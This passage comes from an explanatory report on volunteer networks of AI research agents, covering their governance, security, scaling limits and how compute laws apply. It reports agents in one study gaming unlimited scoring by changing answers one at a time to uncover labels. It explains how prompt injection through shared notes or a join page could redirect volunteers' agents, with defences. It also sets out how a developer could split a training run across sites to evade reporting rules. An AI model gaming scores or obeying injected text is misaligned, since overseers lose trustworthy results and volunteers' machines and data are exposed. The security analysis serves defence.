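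Gao and colleagues tested AutoScientists on 24 biomedical tasks, ranking each result against those of people who had attempted the same task. Its average leaderboard percentile was 74.40%, compared with 66.07% for autoresearch using the same AI model and hardware budget. About five-sixths of the gain came from the nine drug discovery tasks, and the two systems tied on protein engineering. The uncertainty in each average was about as large as the gap between them. The prompts for AutoScientists helped it cover a broad range of approaches by listing possible kinds of model for each type of task.

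On Karpathy's original task, AutoScientists reached a loss of about 0.978 in 34 experiments, while autoresearch needed 65. When both systems started from a script that AutoScientists had improved, AutoScientists found seven more improvements and autoresearch found none in 100 experiments.

These comparisons hold constant either the number of experiments or their computing time, but not the amount of language model use. Nine agents in discussion use the language model more than one agent working alone. The extra use matters little to a volunteer with a generous subscription and a slow GPU, but it would not be worthwhile for someone who donates only AI quota. The agents were also copies of one model under one team's control, so the tests did not show whether strangers' agents would accept criticism or agree on teams.

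### Directing research through a budget

Asaria and colleagues, whose agents compete for computing time, let a human govern the research without assigning any of it. Their system works like a science funding agency:

1. The human governor, called the mayor, writes a call for proposals with a brief, a budget and a time horizon, and chooses which labs receive it. The budget comes out of a limited pool of computing credit.
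2. Each lab has principal investigators, which are long-lived agents with different research styles and appetites for risk. Every investigator decides whether to propose a project or decline. To decline, it must write an argument against doing the work, and the system keeps that argument.
3. Three AI judges score each proposal separately. One considers whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and the third whether it is a bet worth taking.
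4. The top proposals receive grants, and any unspent credit returns to the pool.
5. Each successful investigator directs about a hundred agents, who do the work and report where every number came from.
6. Sceptical investigators apply for grants to repeat or refute the results. At intervals, the investigators hold conferences and read one another's papers, which become the background for the next proposals.

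The gaps between conferences give the labs time to test different approaches before everyone learns which is ahead.

When Asaria and colleagues ran the system, the mayor first directed the labs to improve the early training of language models, without specifying a technique. The labs submitted about 150 proposals and won a few dozen grants. Their work converged on "growing" a large model from a smaller trained one. One lab reported that this reached the same quality with about 30% less computation, even after counting the computation used to train the small model. Other labs tested the claim and did not all agree, so the mayor opened another call to settle it.

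The mayor had a lot of influence without ever telling an investigator what to study. The mayor chose the direction, the invitations, the judges and the size of the pool, and wrote each later call in response to the labs' papers. The agents supplied the specific questions, and the mayor decided which ones to fund.

The judging needs improvement. The judge of boldness scored proposals about 12 points out of 100 lower than the other two judges did, either because few proposals were bold or because the judge was too harsh. One small call for proposals attracted nearly a hundred, since writing one takes an agent very little effort. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared their system with a swarm or a central planner given the same computing budget, so it is unknown whether the institutions produce better research than simpler arrangements would.

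In a volunteer network, the volunteers would own the computing power, rather than a mayor. They could pledge GPU hours to particular calls, much as BOINC users divide their machines' time among projects. This would give them control of the budget, and so more control over the research than they have now. Nobody has tested such a scheme, and popular subjects might attract far more computing power than useful but dull ones, such as repeating other people's experiments.

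### Credit and permission

Clarus, the system for collaboration between strangers' agents, influences who does later research through its records of agents' contributions. Agents first declare what they expect to contribute. After an audit of the work, the system revises their shares of the credit and can update their reputations, which affect whether later projects select them.

When Guo and colleagues tried the system with eight agents, the auditor gave one step a score of zero because the agents had not established where some earlier results came from. The system then rewrote that part of the plan. The team had turned on automatic approval before the run, so no person reviewed the change. Guo and colleagues call the run an illustration. It did not compare the system with any other, and because it included only one project, it gave no evidence of how reputations would affect later projects.

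*Traxia* (Dogah, 2026) proposes a publishing platform for research agents with a stricter rule about permission. Agents would look for gaps in the published research, such as two papers that contradict each other, and propose projects to fill them. This mode is off unless the agent's human researcher turns it on, and the researcher must still approve each project, normally within 48 hours. If the researcher doesn't reply, the platform archives the proposal and the agent does not proceed.

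By contrast, a volunteer in autoresearch@home gives permission once, when joining, for all later experiments. Approving each one would be impractical with about a hundred experiments a night, but a network could require permission again before an agent moved to a new field or goal. Traxia's rule remains untested. Dogah reports no experiments, lists the autonomous mode as a proposal, and leaves for future work whether someone could trick the approval process.

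### Instructions from strangers

Whoever controls the page that volunteers' agents read when they join can command all of their machines. The owner, or an intruder who takes over the page, can change it after the first volunteers have found it harmless. BOINC's code signing protects programs against this kind of substitution, but it would not cover a web page that an agent reads and obeys.

Other volunteers can influence the agent too. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and a stranger's notes as text, and may mistake part of the notes for an instruction. Security researchers use the term "prompt injection" for a deliberate attempt to cause this mistake. Depending on its permissions, a misled agent could delete files, reveal private data or use up a paid subscription. If it also copied the misleading text into the shared memory, other agents could read it.

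A harmful script with a good score could become the baseline in autoresearch@home and run on many machines without having to mislead an agent.

An outsider could also misdirect the research without any command or harmful code, for example by falsely reporting that a promising method had failed.

ClawHub, a catalogue of add-ons for the AI agent OpenClaw, found several of these weaknesses when it scanned the add-on that connects agents to Hyperspace. A new node receives the network's 20 best experiments, and its language model reads them before deciding what to do. ClawHub's *Hyperspace* (2026) warns that a malicious result could influence those decisions. It also warns that the node writes and runs its own scripts, that the add-on's documents describe no isolation for them, and that installation runs a script straight from the company's website.

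The scan covered the add-on's documents but did not run the software, so it identified risks rather than actual attacks. Hyperspace's release list mentions an "Agent Virtual Machine" for security, added in March 2026, which may provide some isolation. ClawHub also warned that users' prompts could reach unknown nodes, although the add-on's instructions describe this feature as off by default.

A second check, ClawHub's *security audit*, found that Hyperspace's software reports what each node's hardware can do, although its privacy statement promises never to transmit system information. The reporting is probably harmless in itself, but volunteers should be able to rely on the statement.

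### Lending a home connection

Hyperspace volunteers can let agents use their home internet connection, an arrangement known as a proxy service. If an agent overloads a website or breaks its rules, the site may block the volunteer's IP address, and any complaint will go to the volunteer's internet provider.

CableLabs (2024), a research organisation for the cable industry, warns that such proxy networks create security and privacy risks for customers and internet providers. Companies often market these networks as a way to earn passive income. Hyperspace rewards volunteers with points and, according to its volunteer guide, gives a bonus of up to 49% to nodes that provide more services.

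The guide lists settings for running all services or only certain ones, such as storage or AI models, but none for research alone. The standard start command chooses services based on what the machine can support. Proxying requires only an internet connection, and the guide does not make clear whether it is on by default. Someone who joined to support research should check whether proxying is on before leaving the program running.

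### How volunteers can protect themselves

The most effective protection is to run the agent on a spare computer or in a virtual machine that contains no personal files or passwords. A misled agent can then damage little except its own work. researchcloud tells agents to work in a scratch folder, but this is weaker because an agent that runs under the owner's account can usually open other folders too, unless the operating system prevents it.

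The agent also needs permission only to edit the training script, use the GPU and publish results. It does not need the owner's email or main GitHub account, and a firewall can block every website except those the project uses. For Hyperspace's archive, the gateway lets agents write only to the project's own repository. A spending limit protects the volunteer's AI subscription. These limits conflict with Karpathy's advice to disable all permissions, but a volunteer can follow that advice more safely inside an isolated machine.

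Designers can reduce the danger further by treating shared text as data. ClawHub recommends checking where other nodes' results come from and keeping them separate from trusted instructions. A network could publish scores and settings in fixed fields, which leave little room for hidden commands. An agent without access to files or the internet could read the longer notes and pass a short list of proposed settings to the agent that runs experiments. This would lose some of the explanation that makes other agents' work useful, and it would not make strangers' code safe to run, so the isolation would still be necessary.

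The page that volunteers' agents read when they join is easier to protect than the experiments, because it may stay the same for weeks. A person could review each version and sign it on an offline computer, as Anderson recommends for BOINC programs. The volunteers' software could then reject any page without a valid signature. Volunteers would still have to trust whoever held the signing key.

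## Can many small experiments advance AI?

Even if a network checks every result and directs its agents well, its findings may not apply to the large models that leading labs train. Each of its experiments trains a tiny model for a few minutes, whereas a leading lab trains a huge one for months.

### What autoresearch achieved

The best-documented success comes from Karpathy's own use of autoresearch, a cut-down version of nanochat, his open-source program for training small language models. In March 2026, autoresearch found changes that cut the time needed to train a model as capable as OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2 on eight H100s by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*.

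Reports of this result mix up several runs:

| Run | Experiments | Changes kept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chart published with autoresearch** | 83 | 15 | Lower loss on a small model |
| **Overnight session on one H100** | 126 | Not reported | Loss fell from 0.9979 to 0.9697 |
| **Full nanochat on eight H100s** | 276 | 29 | Still running at the time of the count |
| **Two days on nanochat's 12-layer model** | About 700 | About 20 | 11% less training time on a 24-layer model |

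Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, links the 276 experiments to the run on eight H100s, which Karpathy planned to leave going "for a while". gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) links the 700 experiments Kahn reports to the work on the 12-layer model. The 276 is probably an early count from the same run as the 700, though neither source confirms this. If so, the number of kept changes fell from 29 to about 20, perhaps because Karpathy retested them and dropped some. adlrocha credits the 11% to the overnight session, but the leaderboard attributes it to a private version of autoresearch working on the 12-layer model.

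The changes also worked on the 24-layer model. nanochat makes a model wider as it adds layers, so doubling the layers gives roughly eight times the parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). Five training runs averaged 0.2690 on a set of 22 tests, above GPT-2's 0.2565. Most of the time saved came from training on about 8% less data, which the better settings made possible.

The agent mainly found oversights. One part of the model spread its attention too widely because a multiplier was missing, and another lacked regularisation, which stops a model from fitting its training data too closely. gu-log reports that Karpathy considered the improvements real but not groundbreaking research.

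The previous record had saved more, cutting the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02, or 27%, mainly by switching to a training dataset that a human contributor had recommended. Autoresearch's agents could not have made that switch, because the file that handles the data is off limits to them.

One finding from the same project did not suit a larger model. In the overnight session, the biggest gain came from halving the batch size to about 262,000 tokens (chunks of text). A month earlier, Karpathy had found that a 26-layer model did best with about a million, and had given nanochat a formula that calculates the batch size from the model's depth. Small batches let a model update more often, which helps when training lasts five minutes. The agent's setting worked in its own test but was about four times too small for the 26-layer model.

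Gao and colleagues sorted the seven improvements that AutoScientists made to an autoresearch script into three groups. Some fitted more training steps into five minutes, some gave the model more capacity, and some made each step more effective. Gains from fitting in more steps depend most on the time limit and the GPU. The largest gain in capacity came with a correction to the learning rate, so the experiment could not show how much each change contributed.

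### Why gains can fade or reverse

Karpathy's 11% gain held when model size increased eightfold, but the gap in scale to a frontier model is far larger. An early nanochat run at GPT-2's level took 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations. Leading labs passed 10<sup>25</sup> operations per run years ago, which is about 230,000 times as many.

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency from better algorithms between 2012 and 2023. They took a small Transformer, the design behind current language models, and swapped its components for older ones to see how much more computation it needed to reach the same loss. Most components reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. Multiplying the separate gains gave a total of 21.7 times, but the measured total was 7.9 times. Because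 improvements can overlap, a volunteer network cannot calculate its total progress by multiplying the gains its agents report.

When Gundlach and colleagues compared designs at several sizes, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, an older design, grew with scale. The Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach a fairly high loss, and about a twenty-ninth to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the Transformer and a better way of dividing computation between model size and data, both of which matter more as computation grows.

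Small experiments had misled researchers about how to divide computation between model size and data. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most extra computation into bigger models. Two years later, a DeepMind team found that model size and data should grow together. Later work attributed the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. The two rules are about equally efficient at that size and differ only in larger runs, so a network of five-minute experiments would have had little chance of revealing the difference.

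Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has favoured developers with the most computing power. However, their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, fewer than the 50 million in autoresearch's starting model, so the conclusion relies heavily on extrapolation. They also found that the smaller component changes gave about the same advantage at every size they tested. Modest gains like Karpathy's may therefore carry over to larger models, while the changes that transform the field are harder to recognise on small ones.

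Their method would suit volunteers. A network could test a change at four sizes instead of one and see whether its advantage grows or shrinks as size increases. This takes more computing per idea and still requires extrapolation, but it would have revealed the batch size problem.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) works out an extreme case of scale dependence. Economists often assume that capability, C, equals the quality of the algorithms, A, times training compute, T. Doubling A then doubles C. The alternative is

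C = min(A, T) × T,

in which better algorithms help only if there is enough compute to exploit them. When A and T are both 10, C is 100. If research agents double A, C stays at 100. It rises to 400 only when T also reaches 20. In a world like this, volunteers could make thousands of discoveries without advancing the frontier until somebody built more data centres.

The same work offers another reading of Gundlach and colleagues' result. Developers may have found algorithms that favour large scale because they were building ever larger models. If so, methods that favour small scale may remain unexplored, and volunteers would be well placed to find them. But the volunteers would be improving small models, which is a different goal from matching the labs.

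Findings from small experiments can also reverse in larger ones. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, Safdar and Saadeldin (2026) let one agent run about 100 image-recognition experiments over ten weeks. Some of its findings on small benchmarks reversed at the next stage, which used both a larger model and a larger dataset, so it is unclear which change was responsible. They suggest retesting earlier decisions whenever the scale changes. On one small benchmark, a single early idea produced about 80% of the accuracy gained, and the dozens of experiments that followed added little by comparison.

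### What cheap screening saves

Small experiments can be useful even when they are inconclusive, because they can identify which ideas to test at full size. A full nanochat run takes 2.02 hours on eight GPUs, or about 16 GPU-hours, nearly 200 times as much as a five-minute experiment on one GPU. Testing 700 ideas at full size would take about 11,300 GPU-hours. Screening them for five minutes each and running the best 20 at full size would take about 380. The saving is worthwhile as long as the short test doesn't screen out too many ideas that would have worked.

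*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) reports that many studies have successfully used small models to predict results at larger scale. But when researchers use small models to choose training data, the choice can turn out wrong once other training settings change. No number of small experiments can establish that a prediction will hold for a large model, so someone still has to test it on one.

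The optimizer Muon is the best precedent for what the volunteers are attempting. It came out of the public contest to train a 124-million-parameter GPT quickly, and Moonshot later used it to train Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters. Muon is evidence that small experiments can contribute to frontier models, but because people invented it, it is not evidence that agents will find the right experiments.

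The cost of confirming a result rises steeply with model size. Doubling a nanochat model's depth gives it about eight times the parameters, which need about eight times the data, so the computation grows roughly 64-fold. adlrocha puts the price of a full run at $48. At that rate, a run at double the depth would cost about $3,000, and one at four times the depth nearly $200,000. Volunteers could raise the money for a few tests at double the depth, but they would probably need a sponsor or an interested lab to go further.

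### Agents with a score to improve

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested whether agents at Anthropic could do more demanding research than tuning a script. The agents looked for ways to train a strong model using labels from a weaker one, which stands in for people supervising AI smarter than they are. Each method's score is the fraction of the gap between the two models that it closes. If the weak model is right 60% of the time and the strong one would reach 80% with correct labels, a method that reaches 70% scores 0.5.

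Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23 on a dataset of chat preferences. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, working 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000. The models in these experiments had 0.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, and each training run took less than two hours, so a network of volunteers with good graphics cards could plausibly attempt something similar.

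The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they could invent new methods while the people tuned old ones, and because they could submit answers for scoring an unlimited number of times. Some agents used the unlimited scoring to cheat, for example by changing one answer at a time to discover the correct labels. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing the agents' ideas on datasets the agents have never used.

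Their own tests of this kind gave mixed results. The best method also worked on mathematics and programming, after some retuning. Another worked on mathematics but failed on programming, where it relied on an ability the strong model largely lacked. The researchers then tried a third method, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by half a percentage point, within the noise. They suspect they implemented it poorly, and they tried only one way of drawing out the model's judgments, so this single attempt does not rule out transfer.

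In the same study, a group of agents improved faster and ended with a higher score when each agent started with a different, loosely worded direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on a few approaches. A volunteer network could easily hand out directions when people join, as researchcloud already does in a simpler form with its assignments.

### Agents with an open question

Much AI research has no score to improve. In what they call a shadow evaluation, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents the central questions of two papers that were not yet public, then asked researchers who wrote the original papers to grade the results as conference submissions. One question was about the personas language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a type of model that works on tables receives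 data that differ from the data it normally handles.

Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in language model credit, separate GPU credit, and full use of a computer. Their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, though the graders found a few minor results interesting. The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty GPU setups and ran hundreds of experiments.

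The agents' first ideas resembled those the human authors had started with, but the agents abandoned them after weak tests on small or artificial datasets and never returned to them. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that human graders later found, and the agents responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half of their language model credit unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have saved the papers.

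Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol. It spent the $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and produced another paper without a novel contribution.

Two questions are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The models are also no longer the best available. Still, volunteer networks could fail in the same way as these agents, because autoresearch also drops an idea after one short test.

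Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how much frontier AI development depends on open-ended research and how much consists of improving known scores. If most progress comes from improving scores, volunteers' agents can already do a useful share of the work. If it comes from deciding which questions to ask and recognising when an approach has failed, running more copies of the same agent will help much less. Prime Intellect's experience supports the second view, since its agents needed new human records to keep improving, even with about 10,000 runs.

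### A volunteer network beside a lab

The published experiments of autoresearch@home used very little computing. Its reported 2,300 experiments took 192 GPU-hours in total. At the speed nanochat achieved on an H100, about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, this would be 3.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, or about eight of the early training runs at GPT-2's level. The true figure is lower because many volunteers had slower GPUs.

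Hyperspace's 333 experiments on its first night took at most 28 hours of machine time. In April it listed 27,247 experiments, a total that its published data do not support. At five minutes each, those would come to at most 2,270 GPU-hours, less than the about 2,400 that Safdar and Saadeldin's single agent used.

adlrocha reports that Hyperspace's agents rediscovered methods such as RMSNorm, a way of keeping a model's internal signals at a steady size, in 17 hours, when human researchers had needed about eight years to develop them. The comparison means little, because the language models proposing the experiments had almost certainly read about these methods already.

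A popular network could be far larger. Suppose a million volunteers, about the number of devices on Folding@home at its peak, each lent a graphics card a fifth as fast as an H100 for eight hours a day. They would supply as much computing as 67,000 H100s running around the clock. Karpathy's claim about the world's untrusted computing power is therefore reasonable as a statement about hardware. But Folding@home grew that large during a pandemic, and fewer people may volunteer to lower a model's validation loss.

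Labs can already put thousands of agents on one problem. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, whereas the 80 or so agents in autoresearch@home could have contributed at most 7,700 in their first four days. The OpenAI run shows how much language model use a lab can afford, while volunteers have to buy theirs. However, OpenAI's agents were doing mathematics, where a computer could check the proof, so their success does not show that a similar group would improve language models as quickly.

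The quality of the agents matters as well as their number. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that public models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimization tasks. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, where they were weakest in the shadow evaluation. METR estimates that the length of software tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months.

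Volunteers benefit from this progress automatically because their agents run on the same public models. But a lab that uses a new model internally for 3.6 months before releasing it would, on METR's trend, have agents that can handle tasks twice as long as volunteers' agents can. Volunteers also use whatever models they have, and these vary in ability. In a Prime Intellect contest to reach a target loss in fewer training steps than the baseline of 3,250, GPT-5.6 Terra needed 3,214, while GLM 5.3 set no record.

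### Research that suits small machines

The safest choice is research aimed at producing a small model, since the results don't have to carry over to a larger one. Shopify's chief executive, Tobias Lütke, applied the autoresearch loop to a model that expands search queries. adlrocha reports that after 37 experiments in eight hours, a model with 0.8 billion parameters scored 19% higher than the company's existing one, which was twice the size. Volunteers could do the same for open models that run on phones or translate uncommon languages, if someone supplies a good test.

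Improving the agents themselves is a promising project for volunteers with no GPU, since it can be done with only a subscription. An agent's harness is the software that surrounds the language model, including its tools and instructions. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), an agent repeatedly improved a harness using Gemini 3 Flash, a cheap model. Most of the gains carried over when the researchers tried the final version with two stronger models. On a set of optimization problems with a $20 budget, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1,858 with the new harness, while the much stronger Claude Fable 5 scored 1,796 with the original one. The gains were smaller on a set of machine learning competitions, where Fable 5 showed no clear improvement. A better harness would also make the rest of the network's research more productive.

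A volunteer network can reasonably work on optimizers and model components if it tests them at several model sizes and finds someone to pay for larger runs. It can also work on faster GPU code, but only for the types of GPU its volunteers own.

Small machines are poorly suited to studying abilities that small models lack. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, methods based on reinforcement learning, or on learning from examples in the prompt, mostly failed because the models were too weak, though they might work on stronger ones. A volunteer network would record such methods as failures. Separate home computers also cannot reproduce the problems of training across thousands of linked GPUs, such as coordinating the machines and recovering when some break down.

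## Do compute rules reach a volunteer network?

The experiments that suit volunteers' machines are far too small for current compute rules to cover. These rules apply when a developer trains one model with a very large amount of computation or, in some proposals, runs a large cluster of chips. A network of research agents trains thousands of tiny models on scattered machines, so it could grow enormously without any model coming near the rules' limits. The rules could apply if volunteers link their machines to train a single model together.

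### What the rules measure

According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the EU's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models above a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations pose systemic risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents.

California's SB 53 sets a threshold ten times as high, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Developers above that threshold must publish a report with each new model, according to the text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from the AGORA database of AI laws. Those with annual revenue over $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act uses the same threshold. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

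The laws differ over what counts toward the total. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* explains that estimates of training compute usually include only the final run of a model's main training, not earlier tests. California and New York add any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. The EU adds all computation meant to improve the model before release, including what is used to generate artificial training data. In all three places, the total covers a single model. Regulators depend on developers to report it because nobody has built an independent way to verify it.

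Other rules apply to hardware. A 2023 US executive order required cloud companies to report clusters that had fast internal connections and could perform 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which would take about 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The international agreement that Scher and colleagues proposed is much stricter. By Rahman's summary, it would ban main training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, monitor those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and require the registration of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s.

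### Thousands of experiments, none of them large

An H100 that runs at about 40% of its peak speed performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second, slightly fewer than nanochat achieved. A five-minute experiment therefore takes

300 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> = 1.2 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations.

If every volunteer in autoresearch@home had used an H100, the 2,300 experiments reported for its first four days would have taken 2.8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, about 1/36,000 of the EU's compute threshold and 1/360,000 of California's.

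| Limit | Operations | Time on one H100 | Equivalent in five-minute experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Monitoring under the proposed agreement** | 10<sup>22</sup> | 10 months | 83,000 |
| **Ban under the proposed agreement** | 10<sup>24</sup> | 80 years | 8.3 million |
| **EU AI Act** | 10<sup>25</sup> | 800 years | 83 million |
| **California and New York** | 10<sup>26</sup> | 8,000 years | 830 million |

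No law adds the experiments together, so the last column shows only how small they are. A million volunteers with home graphics cards could supply as much computing power as 67,000 H100s, enough to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations about every six weeks. But those operations would be spread over some four billion separate models, each using hundreds of millions of times less compute than the EU's threshold.

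The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act defines a "person" to include a "group of persons acting in concert", which might describe a volunteer network. But even if the volunteers counted as one developer, the law's duties would not apply unless they trained a single model above the threshold.

The network's findings do not count toward anyone's compute total either, although they could help a developer stay below a threshold. If Karpathy's 11% saving carried over to a frontier model, which is uncertain, a run of 1.1 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations would shrink to 9.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>, just below the American threshold. A leading lab would more likely use the saving to train a better model and stay above the threshold.

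Volunteers would be adding to a much larger trend of algorithmic improvement. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that rate, after 27 months a developer could match a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations using an eighth of the compute.

The EU's wording might cover a lab's own small experiments, since the lab runs them to improve its eventual model, but 2,300 of them would total only 0.003% of the compute threshold. It would be hard to read the wording as also covering strangers' experiments when the lab had only read the published results.

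Volunteers' work could count more directly if a developer trained a model on it. For Prime Intellect's model INTELLECT-2, a network of more than 800 machines generated attempts at problems, and other machines used the scored attempts for training. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that generating the attempts took four times as much computation as training on them. A research network's records of ideas, code and scores could become training data in a similar way. Under the EU's rule on artificial data, some of the computation used to produce those records might then count toward the new model's total.

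### Training one model together

To train one model on many machines, a developer can give each machine a complete copy of the model and a different share of the data. Each machine works out how its copy should change, then the machines average their changes and update every copy. In a data centre they do this after every batch of data, but home connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI calculates that with uploads of 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days, and the whole training run would take 5,000 years.

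In DiLoCo, a method from 2023, each machine trains alone for up to 500 batches before sharing the total change in its copy of the model. This reduces communication up to 500-fold with a small loss of quality, which grows as more machines join. Using eight machines instead of one is like dividing the training compute by 1.5, and by Epoch AI's rough extrapolation, 10,000 machines would need six times as much computation as a data centre. Developers reduce the traffic further by rounding the numbers, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later.

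Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 2024 with contributors on different continents, in an early large-scale test of distributed training. The machines worked separately for about 38 minutes and then spent seven minutes exchanging updates.

Basic DiLoCo still requires every participant to hold the whole model. In Covenant-72B, a run from early 2026, about 20 participants each supplied eight B200s, a newer and more powerful chip than the H100. Renting eight B200s costs about $50 an hour, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*, so few people could take part. Clark (2026) writes in *ImportAI 449* that the resulting model would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seemed a little old-fashioned by 2026.

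Two other projects split the model itself, so that each machine held only one part. Pluralis Research, the company behind *Agora* (2026), trained Pluralis-8B this way on 330 machines that joined and left over 40 days, and no participant ever held the complete model. Most of the machines were consumer GPUs on ordinary internet connections, so this run came closest to volunteer computing. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, split a much larger model across single GPUs that it rented in five US data centres, but stopped after about two days because of the cost.

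Training compute is usually estimated as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. The last three figures in this table use that estimate.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **INTELLECT-1** | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
| **Covenant-72B** | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| **Pluralis-8B** | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10<sup>22</sup> |
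| **Orion-100B** | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10<sup>20</sup> |

Orion-100B has the most parameters but used about 1/700 as much computation as Covenant-72B. Covenant-72B used about half the amount that the proposed agreement would ban and a twentieth of the EU's threshold. Joint training by strangers is therefore close to the limit in the strictest proposal but still far below the limits in existing law.

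The joint training run on 32 Hyperspace nodes was much smaller. Over 24 hours, the nodes adjusted a small set of parameters added to the model, which they compressed from 5.5 megabytes to 28 kilobytes for each exchange. Fast GPUs completed more than 100 training steps between exchanges, while slow processors completed five to ten. The company calls this the first and largest such run on independent consumer devices. Epoch AI had already described a 7.5-billion-parameter model that Pluralis trained through a volunteer network, and Pluralis-8B later used ten times as many machines.

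In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralised training runs used about a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier training, so they would catch up in about five and a half years if both trends continued. Epoch AI doubts that the organisers can collect enough hardware to catch up this decade.

Epoch AI calculates that the volunteer project Folding@home, at its peak, could have performed 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations in 100 days, which is above the EU's threshold. With Zimmerman and colleagues' more cautious estimate of the peak, the total would be 8.7 × 10<sup>24</sup>, just below the threshold. Kryś and colleagues warn against reading too much into such figures, because protein simulation and AI training put very different demands on a computer.

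### Could a developer hide a large run?

A single developer could also use joint training over the internet to split a large job into pieces that each fall below a reporting limit, a tactic Kryś and colleagues call "compute structuring". The developer might rent chips from several cloud companies, each of which would see only modest use. The model's total training compute would still exceed the legal threshold, but a regulator might never learn of it.

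Rahman built a simulator to estimate what this would cost. It assumes a developer buys the hardware, keeps each site at or below 16 H100s' worth of computing power, connects the sites at 100 megabits per second, and trains for up to two years. The simulator multiplies the number of operations by an efficiency factor to find how much computation in one data centre would do the same job. Most of the loss comes from averaging copies of the model that have learned from different data. This factor ranges from 0.90 to 0.15 and usually falls as sites are added. Waiting longer between exchanges loses another 2–10%, and compressing the updates loses about 1%.

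A further adjustment accounts for limited memory. A small site cannot hold a very large model, so the developer trains a smaller one on more data than is ideal.

| Target | Cheapest hardware | Cost | Data-centre computation for a model of equal quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10<sup>24</sup>** | 2 sites with 16 H100s each | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
| **10<sup>25</sup>** | 34 sites with 16 GH200s each | $31 million | 6.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
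| **10<sup>26</sup>** | 4,706 sites with 16 H100s each | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> |

The first two rows are a serious problem for regulators, since many companies could afford them. The third is less alarming because going from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>26</sup> costs over 120 times as much but provides the equivalent of only about three times as much ideal training. Rahman's targets are for computation after the efficiency loss, whereas the laws count the operations performed. A distributed run would therefore cross a legal threshold earlier than the table implies.

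The estimates for large runs are uncertain. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. Covenant-72B compressed its updates 146-fold with almost no loss of quality, which supports some of the assumptions. The simulator also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good, unrepeated text.

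These costs do not apply to volunteers, who already own their machines. But each site in Rahman's results has at least roughly $700,000 worth of hardware, and the cheapest 10<sup>25</sup> run trains a model with 160 billion parameters, far too big to fit on a gaming card. Volunteers would have to split the model as Pluralis did, at a scale nobody has yet tried with home computers.

### Would a research network count as a cluster?

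The proposed agreement's rule on clusters is the compute rule most likely to cover a volunteer network, because it can treat separate machines as one cluster. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), chips form a cluster if they are in the same place, if the combined bandwidth between machines exceeds 25 gigabits per second, or if they "are networked to perform workloads together".

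Suppose 80 volunteers each lend an H100 to autoresearch@home. Their combined computing power is five times the registration threshold. Their machines are in different places, so the first test does not apply.

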